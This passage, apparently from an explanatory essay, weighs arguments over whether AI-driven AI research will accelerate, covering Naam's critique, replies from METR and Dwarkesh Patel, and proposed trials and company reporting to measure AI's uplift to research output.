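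According to Noahpinion's summary, he also argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and that each further gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last. He adds that faster progress would require exponentially more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly argue that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

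Naam also argues that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating. The main reply is METR's findings at Anthropic, but public benchmark scores can miss a recent change inside one company, so his claim and METR's can both be true of the data each used. In a different reply, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that AI went from unreliable four-digit addition to research mathematics within about three years. He thinks AI research also contains many easy gains for a persistent, highly capable system.

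Patel's comparison works best for problems where a computer can check the answer. Much AI research is not like that, because testing an idea at full scale can require a long and expensive training run. But Naam's evidence about short tasks describes mid-2026 systems, and the range of tasks AI can do has been growing quickly. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could prove him wrong.

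His critique has little bearing on the time from 1% to parity, because that time depends only slightly on feedback unless AI is much further ahead in AI research than in other work. Kokotajlo's 33 months could therefore hold even if the feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself.

### A measurement that would track a

Uplift in finished research would track *a*. A controlled trial could estimate it by randomly assigning comparable research projects to teams with and without AI, then comparing how long they take to produce the same tested improvement. METR's experience suggests that companies would have to assign staff to the trial instead of asking for volunteers, because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

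Cunningham and colleagues call for a slightly different trial, to measure how much an increase in AI capability raises productivity. Giving some teams the newest model and others the previous one would be easier to arrange, but it would show how fast uplift is growing, not how large it is. The difference would also be hard to detect. With *a* at 1 and doubling every five months, a model one index point better would raise output by about 6%, whereas METR's estimates of uplift differ by 16 percentage points.

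They also want companies to report what share of technical advances AI produces. If the advances were weighted by value, this share would approximate AI's share of output, a/(1 + a), for advances that people or AI made alone. For advances that needed both, dividing the credit raises the same problem as dividing a harvest between farmers and their machines.
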